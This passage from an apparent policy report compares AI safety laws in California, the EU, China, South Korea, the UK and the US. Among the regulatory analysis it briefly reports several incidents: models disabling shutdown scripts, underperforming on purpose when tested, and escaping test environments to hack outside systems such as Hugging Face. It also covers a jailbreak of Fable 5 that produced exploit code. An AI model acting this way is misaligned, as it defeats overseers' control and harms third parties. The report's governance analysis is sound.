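The row on cyber ability matters most. The top cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, is nearly the same as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the legal document doesn't attach a fixed response to it. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the level OpenAI deems acceptable. It adds that a model within that level may be approved for continued development. This suggests that a model above it may not be, but that is much weaker than an instruction to halt. When GPT-6 Astra reached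 the Critical level, the instruction to halt was in the Preparedness Framework, which California probably can't enforce.

The Attorney General could still argue that the Preparedness Framework is enforceable. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. OpenAI would answer that it designated only the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the law, and that the Preparedness Framework uses different definitions and doesn't depend on the law's computation threshold. OpenAI seems to have the stronger argument, because otherwise any company that published more than the law requires would increase its own liability.

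A voluntary promise can also have some legal force through SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says, in any venue, about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that told the public it was following its voluntary framework while knowingly ignoring it could violate SB 53, even if the framework itself were unenforceable. It would not violate the ban by openly abandoning the framework.

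The Frontier Governance Framework is mostly worded as one would expect from a company limiting its legal risk. OpenAI is exact where the law or the Code supplies a number. It promises to assess the framework every 12 months, publish its reasons for material changes within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It is also fairly specific about security measures it already has, such as encrypting model weights and requiring several people to approve access. It is looser where the law leaves the content open, saying, for example, that it "may" ask outside experts to help assess risks or safeguards. SB 53 did not necessarily make OpenAI vague, because the Preparedness Framework was already imprecise about safeguards in April 2025, before the law passed.

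### Enforcement in the EU

In the EU, the Code also requires each signatory to write a framework and follow it, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply whatever the framework contains. A vague framework reduces what the state can demand in California, while in the EU it leaves those duties unchanged and gives the company less evidence that it has met them. The duties also apply to Meta, which hasn't signed the Code and has to show compliance in its own way.

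Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can do so if the developer breaches its duties, gives false or incomplete answers to the Commission's questions, or refuses it access to a model. It can therefore penalise obstruction without first proving that the model is dangerous. SB 53 itself doesn't give California the power to inspect models.

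The AI Act can also make a company's promises binding. Before the Commission demands changes to a model, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to make them legally binding and close the matter. As under SB 53, the developer proposes the rule. However, the Commission can refuse an offer it considers too weak, while California must accept the framework as the developer wrote it, provided it covers the ten subjects.

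Signing the Code may also affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when setting fines. Meta can't cite any such commitments, but it also hasn't publicly agreed to the Code's detailed terms on outside testing and security, so it has more room to argue that other methods are good enough.

Neither California nor the EU has much of an enforcement record yet. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI denied this. The European Commission must give a developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before it imposes a fine, so a lack of fines in the first few months would not show that it is lenient.

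### What a fine would deter

A rule deters a self-interested developer only if the chance of punishment times the resulting loss is greater than the cost of complying. For a firm with 20 billion dollars in annual revenue whose only loss is the fine, a fine of one million dollars would be 0.005% of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be 600 million dollars.

| | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act |
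|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $600 million |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.005% | 3% |
| Value of *p* needed if compliance costs $500,000 | Above 50% | Above 0.08% |
| Value of *p* needed if compliance costs $20 million | No value is high enough | Above 3.3% |

Preparing a thorough public report might cost a firm $500,000, while delaying a release for a month might cost it $20 million in lost profit. SB 53's fine can deter the firm from skipping the report, particularly because anyone can see that a report is missing, but it can't deter the firm from breaking a promise to delay, even if detection is certain. The original maximum of $10 million would also have been too low.

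The total penalty could be higher if the Attorney General proved several violations, but the act doesn't specify how to count them. If a firm promised a weekly test and skipped it for a year, that might be one violation or 52. For 52 violations the maximum penalty is $52 million, and a *p* above about 38% would deter a firm that saves $20 million by skipping the tests.

The EU figures are also maximums. If the Commission typically imposed a tenth of the maximum, the fine would be $60 million, and *p* would have to be above one in three to deter the same firm. The calculation also assumes that the whole group's revenue counts, not just that of the company legally responsible for the model in the EU, which for OpenAI is its Irish subsidiary. The maximum fine is never set below 15 million euros, which matters only for firms with turnover below 500 million euros, since 3% of 500 million is 15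 million. A firm with turnover of 100 million euros could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover in the EU, but would face no fine under SB 53.

Fines are only part of *L*. Suppose a successful lawsuit by California also led customers to spend less, reducing the firm's revenue by 1%, or $200 million. The total loss would be $201 million, and a *p* of about 10% would be enough to deter a breach that saves $20 million. Almost all the deterrence would come from the publicity, and the fine would matter mainly because a court had confirmed the breach.

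That works only if someone discovers the breach. SB 53 helps by protecting employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But legislators removed contractors from this protection, so some people who might notice a breach risk more by reporting it. Vague wording reduces *p* further, because the Attorney General may be unable to prove that the company broke a promise even if an employee reveals exactly what happened.

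### Is SB 53 too weak?

The case against SB 53 is that developers write their own rules, the fine is trivial for a large company, and no agency has to check a model before release. The legislature described the law's aim in its findings as more transparency, and didn't claim to have solved these problems. It added that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, while late rules leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and requiring them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. They write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They know the subject well, though some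 who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives incident reports.

Their argument explains why the legislature didn't prescribe particular tests or safeguards. It is less convincing on incident reports, because a law meant to gather evidence should at least cover serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach was among the most informative events of 2026, and SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. A broader reporting duty would have produced more evidence without writing any particular safety practice into law.

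California's low maximum fine makes some sense for a law meant to produce evidence. If the state raised the maximum to $600 million and changed nothing else, companies would have a much stronger reason to remove exact promises from their legal frameworks. The public would then learn less about what companies do, and the Attorney General would have fewer promises to enforce. A large fine works better when the authority sets at least part of the standard, as the EU does, because a company can't weaken that part by rewriting its own framework.

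Some companies covered by SB 53 have since proposed federal rules that go further. In December 2025 Anthropic wanted a federal transparency law with "flexible, lightweight requirements". By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was proposing that developers test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency that could act on the results. OpenAI's proposal that month stayed closer to the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, it would write SB 53 and other recent and pending state laws into federal law. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want the stricter version, since it already does much of this testing and a federal law would impose the cost on its rivals too. But its proposal would also let an agency reject Anthropic's own safety case, which no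 agency can do under SB 53.

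## China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the US federal government

The EU and the three US states build much of their safety regimes around a document that each developer writes for itself, but China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the US federal government do not. China requires companies to complete a state filing process before they open a chatbot to the public, but its guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary. South Korea has a safety law for the largest models, but its fines are too small to matter to a large company. The United Kingdom and the US federal government rely mostly on agreements that companies are free to leave.

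Suppose a developer releases a very capable model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer had signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would break its commitments and probably the AI Act as well. Under SB 53, it would break the law if it had promised the test in its own framework.

### What Chinese law requires

China has no general AI law. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, notes that China took a comprehensive AI law off its 2025 legislative agenda and chose pilots, standards and narrower rules instead.

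Under the most demanding of those rules, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of shaping public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. More than 700 models had gone through registration by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing, and another 48 services followed in March 2026. The regulator expects the filing before a public launch, so it works much like a licence. California has no such control over releases under SB 53, and the EU's Code only requires a report by the time the model goes on sale.

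The assessment is precise but mostly about content. A 2024 specification from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, listed 31 risks, such as violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. They also needed a bank of questions the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those. A national standard replaced the specification in November 2025.

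Company frameworks seldom contain numbers this specific, but the numbers measure how a finished product answers. A question about making a weapon might come up under terrorism or violence, and a model that refused it would pass even if it could have answered it.

Labelling is the other area where Chinese law is exact. Since September 2025, services have had to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, lists the labelling standard as mandatory and three companion standards from the same year as only recommended. The CAC seems to enforce these rules. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the agency sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for violations. The report comes from a small news site, so it is better evidence that enforcement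 happens than of how often.

China's deadlines for reporting incidents are the shortest of any discussed so far. Since November 2025, a company that runs a network in China has had to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, or within one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for most incidents. But the Chinese duty is a general cybersecurity rule that falls on the operator whose network suffers the incident. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would clearly have to report it, but it is less clear whether the developer would.

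Chinese rules also use thresholds based on the number of users, whereas American and European laws use FLOP. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft on companion chatbots and similar services. Under the draft, a provider would have to do a security assessment when it launched such a service, when it made major technical changes, and when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The final rules took effect in July 2026. A user threshold makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as emotional dependence, but makes little sense for weapons or loss of control, because a model with no outside users can still be stolen or escape.

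The general laws behind these rules set the fines. The maximum fine for mishandling personal data is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover, according to China Briefing. A firm with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $1 billion under the 5% limit, while the EU could fine the same firm up to $600 million for failing to assess a systemic risk. China has no comparable fine for failing to assess a catastrophic risk, because none of the binding rules described here requires a company to assess one.

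### Voluntary guidance on weapons and loss of control

China's government takes catastrophic risks seriously in its guidance. TC260 and the national computer emergency centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with guidance from the CAC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as non-binding and counts nearly thirty risks in it.

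The framework warns that extremists could use AI systems to acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It recommends keeping sensitive data from those fields out of the training set. This measure is more specific than anything in SB 53, and it limits the model's knowledge, which refusals leave in place. To address loss of control, the framework calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and for circuit breakers and "one-click control" in extreme situations. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability.

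Framework 2.0 also introduced five risk grades, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Capability thresholds depend only on what a model can do, whereas under these grades a hospital's diagnostic tool could rank higher than a more capable model that writes advertisements.

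TC260 published the next version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Parts of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) read like a response to that summer's incidents. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, models that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a network. The preface adds that AI is starting to improve itself, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads.

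Framework 3.0 criticises both closed and open model releases. The company behind a closed model designs the safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Anybody can weaken or remove the mechanisms in an open model, and the developer can't send a fix to every copy. Most leading Chinese developers release open models, so the second criticism applies to much of China's own industry.

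Version 3.0's recommendations on the largest dangers are still quite general. Its principles include keeping AI under human control and "actively" researching shared rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests that China has yet to decide what those rules should be. The foreign ministry described the framework as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

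### How Chinese guidance becomes binding

These frameworks are voluntary, but they have more influence than that suggests because Chinese regulators tend to turn guidance into standards quickly. TC260 released its first framework in September 2024. Four months later it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling, were in force by September 2025. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks only ten days after version 2.0.

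That draft appeared ten months later, on 15 July 2026. It keeps five levels and bases them on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, human thinking and ethics. The overall level is the strictest one that applies. In one reading of that rule, a care robot with level 1 in three domains, level 2 in another and level 4 for the physical world would get level 4 overall, even though its average is 1.8.

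China Briefing says comments are open until 13 September 2027 and calls the 14-month consultation unusual. The year may be a mistake, because 60 days is a normal comment period for a Chinese national standard, and 60 days from 15 July 2026 is 13 September 2026.

The draft will become a recommended standard, but regulators often use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law. State-owned companies may also write it into their tenders. A recommended standard in China is therefore more like the EU's Code than like the Seoul commitments.

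The table lists the main texts since Framework 2.0 that bear on AI safety.

| Text | Date | Status | Relevance to severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Government policy | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
| National safety benchmark for AI models | In preparation in July 2026 | Not finished | Deals with data leaks and false answers, among other things |
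| Draft standard for grading AI applications | 15 July 2026 | Draft of a recommended standard | Sorts applications by risk |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Voluntary | Covers deception, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control |
| National standard for the safety of AI agents | In preparation in September 2026 | Mandatory once adopted | Could be the first binding rule on loss of control |
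| Draft export controls on AI technology | 16 October 2026 | Draft, but exporters must already register | None directly |

The Opinions on AI agents come from the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as a departure from earlier regulation, which centred on filing, content moderation and data. The benchmark is a state-led project that Chen (2026) reported on in July in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

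The mandatory standard on agents matters most for catastrophic risk. In The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If it contains testable limits on what agents may do, China would have a binding technical rule on a danger that SB 53 leaves to each company's framework. But the standard is still being drafted, and a rule on agents would not necessarily cover a model that explains to a terrorist how to grow a pathogen.

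The export controls have a different purpose but may still affect safety. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 40 proposed additions to China's list of controlled technologies, 14 of them outright bans and 26 requiring a licence. Most of the proposal is aimed at AI. Companies must already register before they sell or license a listed technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner. The rules don't yet settle whether putting a model's weights online counts as an export. If it did, a Chinese authority could stop an open release, more for economic advantage than for safety.

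AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports from November, says Chinese officials are also preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, along with legislation. It gives no timetable.

So far, China's binding rules barely cover catastrophic risk. The first parts of the guidance to become law dealt with content, which fits Sheehan and Singer's judgement that China's binding AI rules have been driven mainly by the aim of controlling politically sensitive content. In the test case, a Chinese developer that never checked whether its model could help with a biological weapon could still launch it after completing the filing and labelling its output.

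### Chinese companies that leave safety to the state

In China, laws came before company frameworks, the reverse of the order in the United States. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published frameworks when the Future of Life Institute compiled its Summer 2026 index, so nearly all their public obligations come from the state.

The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by the American practice of publishing policies voluntarily. This seems to have helped the companies a little, though their ratings were still poor. The index says the rating of each of the three "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Reviewers did note that Z.ai has some ways to respond to incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally, and that Alibaba was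 relatively open about how its models misbehave.

The index mainly criticizes the companies for deferring entirely to the government, which it calls "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. Deference is reasonable for content, because the state has told companies exactly what to do and checks whether they do it. But the criticism is fair for weapons and loss of control, because the binding rules require very little on those dangers and the guidance that covers them relies on companies to act voluntarily.

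Z.ai also has less excuse than the other two, because it signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai. By the time of the index, it still hadn't published the framework those commitments call for.

California's SB 53 could eventually require some Chinese developers to publish safety frameworks, even though China doesn't. Alibaba's group revenue is far above the law's threshold, so it will probably have to publish a framework if it trains a large enough model and offers it in California. DeepSeek's revenue may well be too low for the requirement to apply.

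### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained using at least 10^26 FLOP, almost the same threshold as in the three state laws. The implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how much it could affect people, but no revenue test applies. When the law took effect, the science ministry reportedly thought that no existing model met all the conditions, although Epoch AI had estimated that some exceeded the computation threshold.

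A developer that does fall under these duties must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, since its duty to reduce risk doesn't depend on what the developer has promised. But it sets no maximum level of risk and doesn't require a developer to stop. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea for the ministry to deal with.

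South Korea's sanctions are very weak. If a developer neglects its safety duties, the minister can investigate and order it to correct or stop the violation. The ministry can fine the developer only if it ignores that order, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about one-fiftieth of the maximum under SB 53.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the earliest possible date for one is January 2027. In the test case, if the developer's model met the conditions, the developer would have neglected its duty to assess risks, and the minister could order it to do the assessment. The order matters more than the fine because it might embarrass a company far more if it became public, and a company that wants to sell to Korean customers or to the government has further reasons to obey.

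### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law on frontier models, although in July 2024 the new government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful ones. Data protection and online safety laws apply to AI services, but neither requires a developer to assess catastrophic risk.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Agreements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give it access to models, but it has no legal power to demand that access or to delay a release.

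The institute is better placed to check developers than those who do the checking under most laws. Its staff work for a government, are independent of the developers and can see classified information about threats, which few private evaluators can. But a company that wants to hide a weakness can limit the institute's time or access, and the likely consequence is a worse relationship with the government.

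Open models are an exception, because the institute can download them like anyone else. It did not need a Chinese law to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Standard reports that the model got past one of the institute's own test barriers. The institute can publish its findings about such a model, but by then others will have copies too.

In the test case, the developer would face no consequences under British law. The institute might run the missing test itself if the developer allowed it or the model's weights were public.

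### US federal agreements

The US federal government has an arrangement much like Britain's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, to get access to major new models before and after release. The executive order of June 2026 provides a broader voluntary way for companies to give the government access before release. Developers can legally decline to take part, and those that do take part can release their models whatever the testers find.

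The government can still act against a model by other means. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, days after its release. This power is much stronger than anything in the testing agreements, but it isn't a safety standard because it doesn't set requirements for developers in advance.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company commits itself to the following:

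- monitoring the abilities and alignment of its models in training and in use, above all for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and preventing them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent board committee that oversees all of this and receives reports from the team and the auditor

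On paper, the accord's commitment to an outside check is stronger than SB 53, which lets a developer report that no outsider took part. It may also go further than the Illinois audit, because the accord's auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, while the Illinois auditor only has to check whether the company followed its procedures. A company could follow every procedure for monitoring its agents and still miss a break-in, which only an audit of how well the controls work should find.

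The accord is much less precise. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither names a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which might eventually narrow the differences. The accord also sets no danger thresholds and contains no promise to stop. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own frameworks, are not signatories.

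Breaching the accord has no legal consequence of its own. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The one indirect route to a penalty is SB 53's ban on misleading statements. California could seek a fine if, for example, a signatory falsely told the public that an outside auditor had confirmed its protections against biological weapons.

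In the test case, skipping the biological test would violate the spirit of the accord and probably its wording, since the companies promised to monitor for biological threats. The board committee and the auditor should notice. Whether outsiders found out would depend on what the company chose to publish.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

These voluntary arrangements matter more if the state laws disappear. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and opponents of state AI rules have tried several ways to make that happen.

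In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order he told the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them, and asked for a proposal for a federal law to replace them.

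However, an executive order can't repeal a state law. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the constitution or an existing federal statute, which is harder without a federal law on frontier safety. Congress could override the states directly, but hasn't. Mills still described SB 53 as in force in November 2026. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still lead state legislators to copy California's law rather than write a stricter one.

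The accord could become the basis of a federal law, and its text acknowledges that legislators or regulators may adopt its measures. On the same day, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November. Congress could later use that definition to decide whom a law covers. If the definition were limited to systems that outperform humans at almost everything, it might cover no model now on sale.

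A federal law that copied the accord and overrode the states would require every covered developer to have an outside audit, which California doesn't. But the country would lose California's deadlines for reporting incidents, its protection for whistleblowers and its requirement that developers publish a framework and follow it, unless Congress added these to the law.

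## Which requirements change what developers do

If Congress overrode the state laws, the practical loss would depend on how much they had changed what developers do. So far, they have most clearly affected what developers publish. When training or releases stopped in 2026, it was mostly because a company's models had broken into other organisations' systems or because the government had used export-control law.

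### Six requirements compared

A requirement changes what a developer does if it applies to that developer, demands more than the developer would do anyway, can't be waived by the developer, and is likely to bring consequences if breached. The EU Code of Practice's rule on outside testing meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

The rule covers every company that has signed the Code's safety chapter. OpenAI already works with a range of outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute counts among its strengths, so the rule only adds terms for that testing, such as 20 business days of access and a version of the model with few safeguards. A company that has never used outside testers would have to set up the whole process. Both could use the Code's exemptions, but they would have to justify this to the European AI Office, which receives a full report on each model and would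 notice a missing test. The rule therefore probably requires little change at OpenAI and much more at a company new to outside testing, unless that company is excused because it can't find qualified testers.

The table applies the same conditions to all six requirements. Leading developers are companies like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Smaller developers have less money and fewer safety staff, and their revenue may be above or below the state laws' $500 million threshold.

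| Requirement | Stricter source | Whom it constrains | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Law (the three state laws) | A smaller developer, if its revenue is above $500 million | The leaders published frameworks before any law required them. |
| External evaluation | Law (EU Code) | Both | Leaders use outside testers, but often on tighter terms. A smaller developer may use none. |
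| Weight security | Law (EU Code) | Probably both | Good security is expensive, and companies have kept voluntary promises about it poorly. |
| Incident reporting | Law (EU Code) | Both in the EU; mostly neither in California | California's definition leaves out most incidents that injure nobody. |
| Independent audit | Law (Illinois) | Neither until 2028, then both if revenue is above $500 million | No leading developer has a yearly audit of this kind as a settled practice. |
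| Halting | Company framework (OpenAI's) | A leading developer, weakly | OpenAI decides when a model has reached the threshold. A smaller developer's models are unlikely to reach it. |

The law is stricter in five of the six rows, but three of those depend on the EU and one on an Illinois duty that hasn't started. A leading developer that dealt only with California would have to do little that it wasn't already doing, though SB 53 makes the promises in its legal framework harder to ignore. In the last row, EU law could be stricter than OpenAI's framework if the European Commission uses its power to restrict or withdraw models.

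The case of Mistral, the French developer, casts some doubt on whether the EU's rules are enough by themselves to change what developers do. The EU's duties had applied for ten months when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, yet Mistral had no published framework and got the lowest score of the nine companies in the index. This may be because the Commission couldn't enforce the duties until August. Mistral could also have had an unpublished framework, since the Code doesn't always require publication.

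### Why the laws match industry practice while the grades stay low

CSIS finds that the frontier AI bills that became law mirror what companies already do. Yet companies seem to fall short of what the laws require. The Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+, and it criticized them for lacking the numerical thresholds and strong outside checks that the Code asks for.

The two findings differ partly because they use different standards of comparison. CSIS is referring mainly to state laws, which match developers' practice because legislators removed the parts that didn't. In July 2025, California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53, then removed it before the bill reached the governor. New York legislators dropped a similar duty from their bill, along with a ban on deploying high-risk models. CSIS suggests that SB 53's final text then became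 a benchmark, and other states' bills moved towards it. Illinois kept a requirement for an outside check, but only of procedures.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded companies against absolute standards. They based the risk assessment grades on what companies had done, not on what they had promised.

This doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because companies also seem to match the much stricter Code. CSIS cites a 2025 report in which researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared companies' public frameworks with the Code's safety measures and found a great deal of alignment. But comparing documents, as both this report and the mapping by Stelling and colleagues do, mostly shows that a company has some version of a measure.

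*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, and shows how much the content varies under similar headings. The frameworks tend to mention outside experts, but their role ranges from giving feedback to testing by third parties, and the events that trigger their involvement also differ. A company that asks two professors for comments and one that gives testers a month with the model could both claim to have outside input, but only the second would come close to meeting the Code's terms.

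Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies often don't explain in their frameworks why they chose a threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Most of the frameworks are unclear about whether the people responsible for managing risk will get enough resources. The memo is only indirect evidence about the Code because it uses other standards. Several of the frameworks have also changed since it came out in October 2025.

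A company can also describe a measure in detail but carry it out badly. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of twenty organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. They also cite other research in which even leading firms often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

In Anthropic's break-ins of 2026, for example, its models reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without their cyber safeguards, as is normal for such a test, so safety depended heavily on the isolation that failed.

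For the leading developers, then, depth does seem to explain most of the difference between the two findings. The evidence is stronger for thin documents than for poor execution, because anyone can read the documents. Depth doesn't explain the grades of Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had no published framework.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access without a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations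 regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

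If Anthropic's account is right, the order greatly changed the company's behaviour but did little to reduce the danger. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account. The government could have answered it by publishing its evidence, but it published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

The order's legal basis is clearer than its motive. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order relies on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering items that might be diverted to foreign military intelligence, especially in countries such as China and Russia.

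When the department used these powers against a chatbot, it appeared to be treating a model itself as controlled technology for the first time. It also treated remote access to the model as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions, still on its website, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

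The order met all four conditions for binding in practice. It named Anthropic, required something the company opposed, left licences and exemptions to the government, and took effect at once under a law with real penalties. But it was a poor safety standard, because other developers couldn't tell from it how strong their safeguards had to be. Even extensive testing had not protected Anthropic from the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before the release.

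The known facts don't establish why the government chose Anthropic. The obvious explanation is the reported jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Just Security also reports speculation that the government was targeting the company, which the Pentagon had earlier designated a supply-chain risk. Both explanations could be true.

Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also argued that if the government blocked releases over every narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

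The order also made Anthropic's cooperation with the government less voluntary. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, have its technical staff work beside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. It had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so some of this would probably have happened without the order.

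OpenAI was under no such order, but two weeks after the suspension it agreed to a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Although the executive order describes participation as voluntary, a developer has good reason to agree to a request when a rival has just lost its two best models even though it had not refused any request.

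### Training pauses and the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes OpenAI's slowdown that summer to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services in the same breach, but doesn't name them.

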